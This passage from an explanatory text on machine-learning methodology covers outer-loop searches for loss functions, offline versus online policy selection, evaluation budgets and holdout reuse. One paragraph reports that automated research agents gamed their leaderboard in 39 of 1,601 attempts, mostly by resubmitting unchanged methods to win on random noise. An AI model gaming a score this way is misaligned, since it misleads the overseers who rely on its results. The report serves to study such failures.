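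The researchers then designed a new loss by hand, TA-MPO, based on what they learned from the search. It starts with imitation and gradually shifts to a SimPO loss, which also keeps widening the gap between the preferred and rejected responses after the preferred one becomes more likely. They tried three schedules for the shift, two of which appear here. The language-model columns give win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, with a Llama model as judge.

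| Loss | Robot, mixed-quality data | Gemma 7B, first dataset | Gemma 7B, second dataset | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2,766 | 30.7% | 37.9% | 32.8% |
| TA-MPO, gradual schedule | 3,088 | 27.8% | 33.4% | 36.6% |
| TA-MPO, late and sharp schedule | 2,256 | 35.4% | 39.4% | 41.6% |

The late schedule was the best of the three on every language-model test and the worst on every robot dataset, so an outer loop that relied on the robot scores would have chosen the wrong schedule for language models. TA-MPO with the late schedule beat DPO in all three comparisons, though one of those leads was within the margin of error. After a correction for length, it beat DPO in two of the three. The search was a useful source of ideas, but the losses it produced didn't work well outside the kind of task it had used.

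### A language model that writes loss functions

Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, avoided the jump from robots by running the search on a language model directly. Their outer loop had no neural network for the loss. Instead, GPT-4 wrote each candidate as Python code. Let d now be the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss, which is β times the gap between the two log-ratios. DPO's loss on a pair is then log(1 + e^(−d)). GPT-4's task was to find a better function of the same log-probabilities, in the following steps:

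1. The researchers gave GPT-4 the code of several existing losses and the scores of models trained with them.
2. GPT-4 explained its next idea and wrote the code.
3. A program checked that the code ran and returned any errors to GPT-4.
4. The learner trained a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model on a fixed preference dataset with the new loss, always from the same starting model and with the same hyperparameters.
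5. The trained model answered the 80 multi-turn questions in a benchmark called MT-Bench, and GPT-4, acting as judge, rated the answers out of 10.
6. GPT-4 received the average rating and proposed the next loss.

The weight updates used the preference pairs but not the answers to MT-Bench, which only determined the score. The message asking GPT-4 for the next loss included this score, labeled "fitness", but not the answers.

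The researchers tested about 100 losses this way, far fewer than in the robot search. Each training run took about half an hour on eight GPUs. GPT-4 needed fewer trials because it had already learned a good deal about loss functions and could combine ideas from earlier attempts, whereas evolution strategies make small random changes.

The researchers then tested seven of the best losses in other evaluations. For AlpacaEval, they used models trained on the same preference data but asked them new questions. For summarisation, they trained new models on different preference data, a better test of whether a loss generalises. The last two columns give win rates against GPT-4 and human-preferred summaries.

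| Loss | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 7.888 | 11.2% | 88.3% |
| DBAQL | 7.978 | 10.7% | 84.7% |
| AQL | 7.953 | 11.1% | 81.9% |
| PADLL | 7.941 | 14.1% | 88.5% |
| AQFL | 7.931 | 13.6% | 85.0% |
| CELL | 7.925 | 10.3% | 86.3% |
| LRML, later named DiscoPOP | 7.916 | 13.2% | 87.6% |
| PFL | 7.900 | 8.2% | 79.8% |

All seven beat DPO on MT-Bench, the score the search used. Only three clearly beat it on AlpacaEval, and DBAQL, the winner of the search, wasn't one of them. On summarisation, only PADLL scored higher than DPO, and by much less than the margin of error.

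The MT-Bench scores were probably too close together to rank the losses reliably. The winner led DPO by 0.09 points, and two DPO models trained with the same recipe differed by almost as much. The publicly released one scored 7.810, which is 0.078 below the researchers' own.

Lu and colleagues chose DiscoPOP as their main result because it did consistently well on the new tasks and had unusual properties. This was a sensible way to choose, but DiscoPOP's 13.2% on AlpacaEval may be somewhat inflated because the loss was picked partly for results like that one.

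### An unusual loss and its limits

DiscoPOP blends DPO's loss with an exponential one:

$$f(d)=\big(1-\sigma(d/0.05)\big)\log(1+e^{-d})+\sigma(d/0.05)\,e^{-d}$$

At the start of training, d is 0 and the loss is 0.847. If the model begins to favour the preferred response and d reaches 0.05, the loss rises to 0.875. The loss falls below its starting value only once d passes about 0.15. For a pair at d = 0, the update therefore pushes the model toward the rejected response. A researcher would probably dismiss such a loss without testing it, and Lu and colleagues can only suggest possible reasons why it works.

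If the researchers had relied on an offline score instead of running the trained models, they might also have rejected DiscoPOP. Of the four losses they compared, it was the least accurate at telling preferred responses from rejected ones in held-out preference data. Tang and colleagues likewise found little connection between this kind of accuracy and the quality of a model's responses.

The search used β = 0.05 in every run, and DiscoPOP's performance depended on β. In a third test, which trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, DiscoPOP did slightly better than DPO at β = 0.05 and 0.1, but it had trouble converging at 0.01 and below or at 2.5 and above. At 0.01, the model got stuck writing mostly negative reviews.

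The formula suggests why. The gap between the two log-ratios has to reach about 3 to get past d = 0.15 when β is 0.05, but 15 when β is 0.01, so the model is less likely to get past the hump at the smaller β. The outer loop can't select against this weakness if it never affects the scores.

### AI agents as the outer loop

By 2026, AI agents were running whole outer loops, including the choice of experiments. In Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) introduced an agent that fine-tunes models to reduce safety failures such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

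Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, applied a similar approach to ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with harmful requests. For each one, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small open-weight model for up to 48 hours. An agent repeated these steps:

1. It read a survey of earlier research and the results so far, then wrote a description of a new method and the code for it.
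2. A monitor, also based on Claude Opus 4.8, checked the code against the rules.
3. The code trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
4. A separate program tested the trained model on three to five safety benchmarks and posted the scores for all five agents to see.

The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved. For a benchmark b, the fraction was

$$\text{closed}(b)=\frac{\text{score}_b-\text{baseline}_b}{1-\text{baseline}_b}$$

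A model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 would close half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which rewards improvement on every benchmark. Three fractions of 0.4 give a mean of 0.4, but 0.8, 0.8 and 0 give a mean of 0. The researchers also disqualified any method that significantly harmed the model's general abilities.

The agents could change almost anything about training, including the data, so the scheme no longer fits θ(ζ) = A(D; ζ) with a fixed D. The monitor's rules banned benchmark data and text from the agents or other stronger models, but they didn't require offline training. About 74% of the methods used text that the target model had written. Those runs were offline if the model wrote all the text before training, and online if it kept writing during training.

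The best-scoring method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark that the agents never saw. The researchers then used this benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so they no longer treated it as a test of the chosen methods. They tested those with Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through simulated conversations. The chosen methods beat the untrained models on almost every failure and conversation length, and they also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise.

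For seven of the failures, experienced safety researchers also proposed methods, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven. But the agents could learn from how earlier attempts scored and the researchers couldn't, so the result may reflect the value of an outer loop as much as the quality of the agents' ideas. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison. They also note that the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy scores, which biases it upwards.

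In a separate experiment, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 could change only the training data, not the training method. This resembles an outer loop that adjusts data weights, except that the agent could also create new examples. It tried more than 50 datasets on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best had about 2,400 examples and brought the model to 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent used Petri scores to guide its search, so the 65% isn't an independent test result.

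These schemes need a score that reflects what the researchers want. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research involves vague tasks whose results are hard to check, and that automated work on them could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose failures that existing benchmarks measure.

Even with good benchmarks, an agent can raise its score without improving the model. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score through random variation. One of these resubmissions reached the top three on its leaderboard.

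## How much online tuning offline results contain

For an offline method, researchers usually publish the score of the best of several policies, which they usually identify by running them all. Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020) objected in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that this breaks the offline assumption, because running every candidate is often infeasible.

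A team that runs the candidate policies and keeps the one that performs best is doing online policy selection. In offline policy selection, the team chooses among the same candidates using only its logged data.

### Choosing a policy from the logs

Paine and colleagues proposed the following workflow:

1. Train several policies offline with different hyperparameters.
2. Estimate how good each policy is from the logged data alone.
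3. Run the k policies with the highest estimates in the real environment.

The second step is off-policy evaluation, the estimation of J(π) from another policy's data. Besides importance sampling, with its high variance over long episodes, a team can fit a model of the environment and run the policy inside it, in which case the model's errors carry over to the estimate. Paine and colleagues used fitted Q evaluation (FQE), which learns values as Q-learning does but keeps the policy fixed. Each update moves Q(s, a) toward

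$$r+\gamma\,Q\big(s',\pi(s')\big)$$

so the value of the next state depends on what the policy would do there, and not on the action with the highest estimate. The policy's score is the average value of its first action over the states in which recorded episodes began.

On the clinic's 101 records, FQE would correctly value policies that always raise or always keep the dose. But it would estimate 12 months in range for a policy that always lowers the dose, instead of the true 3, because of the one lucky record. FQE can't correct a misleading record, so its ranking is most trustworthy for policies that mostly do what the doctors did.

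Paine and colleagues trained 256 policies on each of ten simulated tasks, using three algorithms. Behaviour cloning imitates the recorded actions, critic-regularised regression (CRR) imitates them but favours those with high estimated values, and D4PG seeks the actions with the highest estimated values. They then ran every policy for 100 episodes to find its true value.

The value estimates that the learners produced during training were too high on every task. On the simulated humanoid tasks, which were the hardest, they made D4PG look like the best algorithm when it was the worst. FQE reduced the overestimates. For cloning and CRR, the correlation between the FQE ranking and the true one was above 0.9 on most tasks, where 1 is a perfect match. For D4PG on the humanoid tasks, the correlation stayed low.

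Paine and colleagues also measured the gap between the best policy overall and the best of the five ranked highest. For cloning and CRR, it was often close to zero. But finding the best of those five requires running them, so the result still assumes five online evaluations. FQE also has its own hyperparameters. The researchers took these from an existing CRR program and left open how to choose them.

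### The expected best of B policies

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2022), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, accept that teams will run some policies online but ask them to report how many. They call this number the online evaluation budget, B. A team that tries N settings and runs all the resulting policies online has B = N, but papers often don't state N.

Suppose the true scores of the N policies, from worst to best, are V₁ to V_N. The team picks B of them at random, learns the score of each, and keeps the best. Its expected score is

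$$\hat\theta_B=\sum_{i=1}^{N}V_i\left[\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^{B}-\left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^{B}\right]$$

The bracketed term is the probability that policy i is the best of the B draws, meaning that all the draws come from the lowest i policies but not all from the lowest i − 1. The published equation has an extra factor of 1/N, apparently a misprint. The formula originated in language processing. It is useful because one round of training gives the expected score for every B.

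Suppose five policies score 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and each is equally likely to be drawn. With B = 1, the expected score is their average, 60. With B = 3, the best of the three draws scores 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 with probability 1/125, 7/125, 19/125, 37/125 and 61/125 respectively, so the expected score is 84.

| Evaluations (B) | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60 |
| 2 | 76 |
| 3 | 84 |
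| 5 | 91.7 |
| 10 | 97.7 |

The algorithm, the dataset and the five policies are the same in every row. If a paper reported the best score from running all five policies, that score would be 100, which is 40 points more than a team can expect if it trains and uses one policy.

Under the formula, the team can pick the same policy twice. If the team never repeats a policy, three evaluations give 90. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov's figures for a simulated hopping robot seem to be calculated without repeats, because cloning had three settings and its expected score at B = 3 equals the score of its best policy.

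### Rankings at different budgets

Those figures come from results that another group published in full. The table shows the expected return at three budgets, then the return of the best policy, the figure that papers normally report.

| Algorithm | B = 1 | B = 3 | B = 8 | Best policy | Settings tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 1,794 | 2,179 | – | 2,179 | 3 |
| CQL | 1,773 | 2,072 | 2,391 | 2,832 | 30 |
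| PLAS | 1,475 | 1,996 | 2,316 | 2,507 | 15 |
| BCQ | 1,325 | 1,742 | 1,986 | 2,062 | 12 |
| CRR | 1,013 | 1,477 | 1,636 | 1,668 | 12 |
| BREMEN | 883 | 1,318 | 1,691 | 1,795 | 12 |

CQL (conservative Q-learning) beats cloning by about 650 when judged by its best policy, but with three evaluations, cloning is ahead by about 100. CQL also had ten times as many settings, so part of its final lead comes from having more chances to score well. CRR and BREMEN swap places between B = 4 and B = 8.

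Kurenkov and Kolesnikov then ran their own tests on energy management, finance and an industrial control problem, trying the same number of settings for each algorithm. Cloning was again competitive with CQL and another offline method when the budget was small. It lost its lead in several of the robot tasks as the budget grew.

They make a related criticism of research on deployment efficiency, including Matsushima and colleagues' work on BREMEN. The deployment counts cover a single run, but the researchers chose their hyperparameters by comparing runs. If a team tries five step sizes and each run uses five deployments, the team has deployed 25 policies.

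Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of analysis on a much larger scale in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*. They trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets and evaluated each policy for 100 episodes, about 16 million episodes in all. On continuous-control tasks such as robot movement, most of the improvement in the best score came within the first 25 to 50 settings tried. The ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle, so researchers can find a strong policy well before they can tell which algorithm is better.

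In 92% of the combinations of algorithm and dataset, the score varied more with the choice of hyperparameters than with the random seed. Papers often report the variation between seeds as their measure of uncertainty, which leaves out the source of uncertainty that is usually larger for a team that hasn't yet tuned anything.

Cloning again did better than its reputation suggests. After tuning, it ranked near the middle on continuous control, whereas earlier comparisons often placed it near the bottom. On Atari games, a version that imitates only the better records came first and plain cloning second. Poor tuning of the other methods therefore doesn't fully explain cloning's good results at small budgets.

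### Four settings under one name

Two teams can use "offline" to mean quite different amounts of access to the environment. *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four settings. Deployment here means the point at which performance starts to count.

| Setting | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | The team trains one policy and never runs it | The policy stays the same |
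| Selection before deployment | The team trains several policies, runs a limited number of evaluations and picks one | The policy stays the same |
| Selection after deployment | The team trains several policies and runs none of them | The team switches between them according to their results |
| Offline-to-online | The team trains one policy offline | The learner keeps updating its weights on new data |

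The clinic's search for α, with three networks and 600 trial patients, is selection before deployment. If the clinic had deployed the networks immediately and switched between them, the search would be selection after deployment, and the outcomes of patients who got the worst network would count against the result.

Jackson and colleagues argue that many offline papers belong in the second row but don't acknowledge it, because they report scores after extensive tuning in the test environment. Some also use different hyperparameter ranges for different tasks, which amounts to proposing a new method for each task. Jackson and colleagues therefore define a method as an algorithm together with a fixed range for every hyperparameter.

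*Provable Offline Reinforcement Learning for Structured Cyclic MDPs* (2026) is a recent example of online tuning. It compares two learners that use random forests, and chooses the number of trees for each by running policies with 100, 200 and 300 trees for 100 fresh trajectories each. In Jackson and colleagues' terms, this is selection before deployment with 300 evaluation episodes per method. The paper describes the procedure, so readers can see what the scores depend on, and it uses a different random seed for its later tests.

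### Paying for each episode

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov count policies, so a policy that runs for one episode costs as much as one that runs for a thousand. Their formula also assumes that the team learns each policy's true score. Jackson and colleagues count episodes instead, and each episode gives only one noisy return. Their protocol works as follows:

1. Draw 20 settings at random from the method's range and train a policy with each.
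2. Run every policy for many episodes and store the returns.
3. Draw 8 of the 20 policies.
4. Let a bandit algorithm choose one of the 8, and give it one stored return from that policy. The bandit favours policies with a high average so far, plus a bonus for those it has rarely tried.
5. After each episode, note which policy looks best and look up its true average.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 500 times and average the results.

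This gives a curve of the score a team could expect after 1, 2, 3 or more episodes of tuning. The scores in most papers correspond to the far end of the curve, where episodes are unlimited.

Jackson and colleagues tested ten algorithms on nine datasets, and none did well on all of them. ReBRAC, which penalises departures from the recorded actions, ranked first for at least one number of episodes on five datasets, and implicit Q-learning (IQL) did so on four. Outside the simulated walking and running tasks, three methods that learn a model of the environment never ranked above sixth and didn't beat behaviour cloning. The papers that introduced these three methods had tested them only on the walking and running tasks.

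Some curves dipped, meaning that a few more episodes led to a worse choice. Jackson and colleagues traced one dip to what they call distractor policies, which have a lower average than the best policies but a higher maximum. Suppose the clinic has eight networks. Six keep pressure in range for 8 months with every patient. The other two are distractors, which keep it in range for 10 months with half of their patients and 4 months with the rest, for an average of 7.

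If the clinic tries one randomly chosen network on one patient and then adopts it, the expected result is 7.75 months. If it tries all eight on one patient each and adopts the one with the highest return, there is a 75% chance that a distractor returns 10 and is adopted, and the expected result falls to 7.25 months. With many more patients per network, the averages would approach 8 and 7, and the clinic would choose correctly.

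Kurenkov and Kolesnikov's formula can never show such a dip, because an extra evaluation can only help under that formula. The dip also grew when Jackson and colleagues gave the bandit more policies to choose from. A team that can run only a few episodes may therefore do better with fewer candidate policies.

### How much testing a team can really do

Many teams can run some tests, so the strictest case, B = 1, applies to few of them. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov argue that the right budget depends on the problem and on resources such as time and hardware. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes how Facebook uses Horizon, its reinforcement-learning platform, to decide when to send notifications. The first policy learns from the previous system's logs. Facebook then uses estimates from logged data to choose which policies to test online, and a policy that passes goes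 to a fraction of users.

In that example, the new policy performs about as well as the old system at first and improves as it retrains each day on data it generated. Only the first version is offline, and most of the gain comes from later versions.

An unwanted notification does much less harm than a wrong dose. With the five policies that score 20 to 100, three random draws raise the expected best score to 84, but there is a 49% chance that at least one draw is the policy that scores 20, and testing that policy means subjecting someone to it. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov acknowledge that their measure suits risky settings poorly because it counts only the best result.

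Omi and colleagues question whether evaluation is still the scarce resource, because modern policies can have billions of parameters and training dozens of candidates may take more resources than running them. They used their results to find default settings that work well across datasets and reduce the tuning a new task needs. Their argument is convincing for simulators and laboratory robots. It is less convincing for the clinic, where testing 25 settings on 200 patients each would take 5,000 patients.

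A team that can run only a limited number of episodes may want to train on them as well as use them to choose a policy. Bozkurt, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* that earlier selection methods use the whole interaction budget to find the best pretrained policy, which may not be the one that improves most with fine-tuning. In their experiments, some policies improved steadily, others got worse after a good start, and changing only the random seed could change the outcome.

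Their method starts with 16 policies and initially tries them in the order FQE ranks them. After each round of fine-tuning, it measures the policy's return, forecasts how high that return might go with the remaining budget, and switches if another policy looks more promising. They report improvements over the usual approach on simulated robots. The final policy has learned from online data, so it belongs in Jackson and colleagues' fourth setting. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that this setting "is not a loophole around safety", since a policy that collects new data has to meet the safety requirements of any online system.

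### Estimating without running anything

Offline policy selection has had mixed results since Paine and colleagues' early, optimistic results. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov found that no selection method was best in every test, and that picking policies at random sometimes worked as well as any of them when the budget was small.

*From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a study of when buses should wait at stops to stay evenly spaced, uses Paine and colleagues' workflow. It ranks policies by the average value that each learner assigned at the end of training, then checks the ranking by running every policy for 100 episodes, which is possible only because the buses are simulated.

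*When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) reports on a real online marketplace. The candidates' uncertainty intervals were wide and overlapped, so the paper treats its ranking as directional and doesn't claim that any candidate is significantly better than another. Logged data may help such a team decide what to test first, but the team still needs to run the test.

The evaluation method may itself need tuning. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) chose its estimator's settings by their average error in five pilot runs. Measuring that error requires the true values, which a team with only logs doesn't have.

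A simpler weakness is that many teams train and evaluate on the same records. *Data-Efficient Pipeline for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data* (Nie, Flet-Berliac and colleagues) recommends splitting the data. If the clinic split its records in half and the lucky record fell in the training half, the learner might decide to lower the dose, but the half used to score the policy would contain no lowered doses to confirm that choice.

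A single split of the data is unreliable when good outcomes are rare, because one half may contain hardly any of them. Nie and colleagues prove that relying on one split can carry a substantial chance of selecting the wrong algorithm. Their pipeline therefore splits the data at random several times, trains and scores every candidate on each split, and averages the scores. It then retrains the algorithm with the best average, using the same hyperparameters, on all the data.

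They compared this with five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts and uses each in turn for scoring. The table gives the true return of the selected policy on four simulated tasks, including sepsis treatment.

| Task | Cross-validation | Two random splits | Five random splits | Best available policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, 200 patients | −20.32 | −13.01 | −7.85 | −1.94 |
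| Sepsis with hidden information, 1,000 patients | −1.92 | 2.40 | 6.75 | 7.86 |
| Robot arm moving an object | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Hopping robot, mixed data | 2,530 | 3,481 | 3,658 | 3,658 |

With five splits, the procedure chose a policy close to the best one on three of the four tasks. The first row shows how much harder the choice is with 200 patients, and the advantage of five splits over one shrank as the dataset grew to 5,000. Because the final policy is trained on every record, a clinic that used this procedure would have no data left to reliably estimate the policy's performance.

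In *No More Pesky Hyperparameters*, Wang, Sakhadeo and colleagues (2022) consider a different case, in which the learner will keep learning after deployment and the team needs to choose settings such as its learning rate. They fit a simulator, called a calibration model, to the logs and run the learner in it with each setting. The real system then uses the setting that led to the best learning in the simulator.

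The simulator has to show which settings learn well, but it doesn't have to be accurate enough to produce a good policy, since the learner will correct its policy with real data. It must also remain stable over thousands of steps, and someone has to decide what it does when the learner tries an action missing from the logs. *No More Pesky Hyperparameters* notes that a pessimistic guess would favour settings that avoid such actions, while an optimistic one would favour settings that explore them.

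*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of statistical problems in the field, describes a similar approach for apps that send people health prompts. Before each deployment, researchers build simulators of how the next group of users may respond and use them to choose a learning algorithm. They then use data from that deployment to improve the simulators for the next one. Researchers make each choice without a trial on the new users, but from the second deployment on, the choice depends on data that earlier versions of the system collected.

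## When an evaluation counts as training

The clinic chose α by running three networks on 600 trial patients. Whether those trials count as training depends on which of these questions one is asking:

- Do the evaluated episodes enter a weight update?
- Does the score change which policy the team ends up with?
- How much information about the episodes reaches the final policy?
- Can the process find a policy that scores well but lacks the quality the score stands for?

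The four answers are yes, yes, a great deal and yes for ordinary online training, and no, no, none and no for a final test, whose result doesn't change the policy. For outer loops, the answers are mixed.

| Use of the evaluation | Episodes enter a weight update | Score changes the policy | Information passed | Can find policies that game the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final test | No | No | None | No |
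| Picking one of 20 trained networks | No | Yes | Very little | Only if one of the 20 already does so |
| Tuning α over many rounds | No | Yes | Little | Only among the policies that some α produces |
| Learning a weight for every old record | No | Yes | Possibly a lot | Yes, as far as the records allow |
| Setting every network weight from scores | Yes, through the returns | Yes | A lot | Yes |
| Adding the trial records to D, ignoring the scores | Yes | No | A lot | Yes, if the recorded rewards have the same flaw |

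In the last row, the episodes change the weights, although nobody looks at the average. Picking one of 20 networks is the reverse case, because the choice depends only on the average and the learner never receives an episode.

Selecting a bad policy can take very little information. Suppose one of the 20 networks keeps blood pressure in range with doses that leave patients too dizzy to walk. If the score counts only months in range, that network may score highest and be selected.

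If training means computing weight updates, the answer to the first question determines what to call the learner. The other questions matter more to someone deciding whether to trust the result.

### The learner, the policy and the procedure

People who agree on all the facts about the clinic's search can still disagree about whether it was offline, because they use the word to describe different things.

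The learner is the inner loop, and it trained offline. Given the same ten years of old records and the same value of α, it would have computed the same weights even if the trials had never taken place.

The final policy is the network the clinic kept. Its weights came entirely from old records, but the clinic used the trials to choose it.

The whole procedure used the old records and data from the 600 trial patients to produce a network. It was online because it ran policies in the environment and the results changed what it did next.

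Each description suits a different concern. A patient who wants to know whether a network could have memorised her readings should ask about the learner. A hospital that can't run trials should ask about the procedure, which it won't be able to repeat. Anyone interpreting the final policy's score needs to know how the clinic chose that policy.

The policy depended on the trials because the clinic needed them to find the right α, but it hardly depended on which patients took part. The best two networks kept pressure in range for about 7.2 and 6 months, a difference of about seven standard errors, so a different 600 patients would almost certainly have led to the same choice.

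### From one setting to every weight

How close an outer loop comes to training depends on what it can change.

At one extreme, ζ is a single coefficient, such as α, and choosing it is ordinary tuning. In the example, the possible values of α produce only three policies (always lower the dose, always raise it, or always keep it the same), so the outer loop can only choose among those three, however long it runs.

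At the other extreme, ζ contains every weight in the network. The inner loop then has no weights left to train, so θ(ζ) = ζ and the old records are not used. The outer loop can still use evolution strategies, as Alfano and colleagues did to learn a loss function, but it now applies them to the policy's weights. This is online training because the changing policy produces the episodes whose returns determine each update. Unlike a policy gradient, evolution strategies never calculate how the weights affect each action.

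This case shows that an evaluation can be training even if it returns only an average score, because enough average scores can train a whole network.

Weights on individual records lie between these extremes. The outer loop can strengthen, weaken or remove each record's contribution to an update, but the update's direction must still come from some combination of those contributions.

To compare this with tuning α, suppose the clinic divides patients into ten groups by age and kidney function, and the old records include all three doses in every group. As α rises, the best dose in each group changes at most twice, so a single α for all groups can produce at most 21 policies. With a separate weight for each record, the outer loop could choose each group's dose by setting the weights of the other two doses' records to zero, which allows 3¹⁰, or 59,049, policies. The learner is offline in both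 cases, but in the second the outer loop makes nearly all the decisions.

Researchers who build training sets for language models often do something similar by hand, with weights of 0 and 1. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) describes retraining a model repeatedly to refine subsets of its data, using a group of benchmarks to guide the changes. The gains were larger on those benchmarks than on others held back from the process, as one would expect if the data had been partly fitted to the first group. But the held-back benchmarks were also harder, which explains some of the difference, and models trained on the final dataset improved on them too. The paper defends the practice as a necessary compromise, because improving a dataset requires some measure of progress.

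The learner's own training becomes online once the clinic adds evaluated episodes to D and trains on them. The case is less obvious if a nurse reads the language model's trial answers and writes new training answers to correct its mistakes. The model wrote none of the new data, but the dataset is no longer fixed in advance because its contents depend on the model's trial answers.

### How much a choice can reveal

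Suppose the clinic trains 20 networks on the old records, tries each on 100 patients, and keeps the one with the best average. Choosing one of 20 networks gives at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits of information, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The trials produced 24,000 such answers, one for each patient's pressure in each month, and a learner that trained on the trial records could use all of them.

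Even 4.3 bits are enough to make the winner look better than it is, because the network with the highest measured average usually scored that high partly by chance. This effect has a limit. Let each patient's score be the share of the year spent in range, from 0 to 1. Let μ_i be network i's true average, φ_i its measured average over n patients, and T the network with the highest measured average. The expected inflation is E[φ_T − μ_T].

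Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result about bounded random quantities, gives for every λ

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda(\varphi_i-\mu_i)}\right]\le e^{\lambda^2\sigma^2/2},\qquad \sigma=\frac{1}{2\sqrt n}$$

With 100 patients, σ is 0.05. The winner's error can't exceed the largest error among the m networks, and the exponential of the largest error can't exceed the sum of all m exponentials. For positive λ, this gives

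$$e^{\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\varphi_T-\mu_T]}\le\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda\max_i(\varphi_i-\mu_i)}\right]\le\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda(\varphi_i-\mu_i)}\right]\le m\,e^{\lambda^2\sigma^2/2}$$

The first step is Jensen's inequality. Taking logarithms and dividing by λ leaves (ln m)/λ + λσ²/2, which is smallest when λ = √(2 ln m)/σ. So

$$\mathbb{E}[\varphi_T-\mu_T]\le\sigma\sqrt{2\ln m}=0.05\times\sqrt{2\ln 20}\approx0.12$$

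On average, then, the winner's score is too high by at most 0.12, or about a month and a half out of twelve.

The actual inflation is often much smaller. It would be about 0.09 if all 20 networks were equally good and each patient was equally likely to be in range all year or never. If each visit instead had an independent 60% chance of success, patients' yearly scores would vary less, and the inflation would be about 0.03.

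The inflation also shrinks when one network is clearly best. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (Russo and Zou, 2015) proves a more general bound that replaces ln m with the mutual information between the choice and the measured scores. This mutual information is roughly how much the choice depends on which patients happened to be sampled. It is close to zero if the same network would score best with almost any group of patients. In the paper's simulation with 1,000 candidates, the inflation fell as the lead of the one good candidate grew.

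Their result also suggests a way to reduce the inflation. If the clinic picks at random from the five highest-scoring networks, the bound falls from 0.12 to 0.08, because the choice reveals less about the noise. But the clinic will sometimes adopt a worse network.

### When later policies depend on earlier scores

The calculation above took the 20 networks as given, but in most outer loops, one policy's score influences how the learner trains the next. This is an adaptive search, and its effect depends on whether each policy gets new episodes.

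If every network treats new patients, earlier scores carry no information about the next group's luck. Hoeffding's lemma still applies to each new network, so the limit for 20 networks remains 0.12. An outer loop that always runs fresh, independent episodes is therefore less vulnerable to adaptivity than one that reuses a test set.

Searches over language models often reuse the same test set. Lu and colleagues scored every candidate loss on the same 80 MT-Bench questions. A test set has quirks, such as an unusual number of questions on one subject, and later candidates can come to fit those quirks.

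Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, name hyperparameter tuning as a prominent example of this problem. One of their arguments bounds the risk by counting the analyst's possible next steps. If all the feedback so far fits into k bits, it can lead to at most 2ᵏ different next steps. If each of these steps would have a probability β of a misleading score when fixed in advance, the step the analyst actually takes has a probability of at most 2ᵏβ.

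Combined with Hoeffding's inequality for scores between 0 and 1, this gives the number of test cases that is sufficient to keep the error within τ with probability 1 − δ:

$$n=\frac{k\ln2+\ln(2/\delta)}{2\tau^2}$$

The table uses an error of 0.05 and a probability of 95%.

| Feedback from the test set before the final score | Bits | Test cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 740 |
| A choice among 20 policies fixed in advance | 4.3 | 1,340 |
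| Up to 50 answers to "is this the best so far?", stopping at the seventh yes | 24 | 4,000 |
| Twenty average scores, each to the nearest percentage point | 133 | 19,200 |

These guarantees cover the worst possible search, and an ordinary one will usually need far fewer cases. But they show why the form of the feedback matters, since an outer loop can get much more information about the test set's quirks from 20 average scores than from 50 yes-or-no answers.

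Dwork and colleagues also ran an experiment in which a reused holdout set failed badly. They generated 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could truly do better than 50%. Their simulated analyst then did the following:

1. It measured how strongly each attribute correlated with the label in the training set.
2. It kept only attributes whose correlation had the same sign in the holdout set and was large enough in both.
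3. It combined the 500 strongest into a classifier, taking the sign of each attribute's vote from the training set.
4. It measured the classifier's accuracy on the same holdout set.

Measured accuracy was over 63% on both the training and holdout sets. The analyst had used the holdout records only to choose which attributes to keep, not to set how each attribute voted. The holdout records were not training data if training means updating weights, yet the holdout score was about as misleading as the training score.

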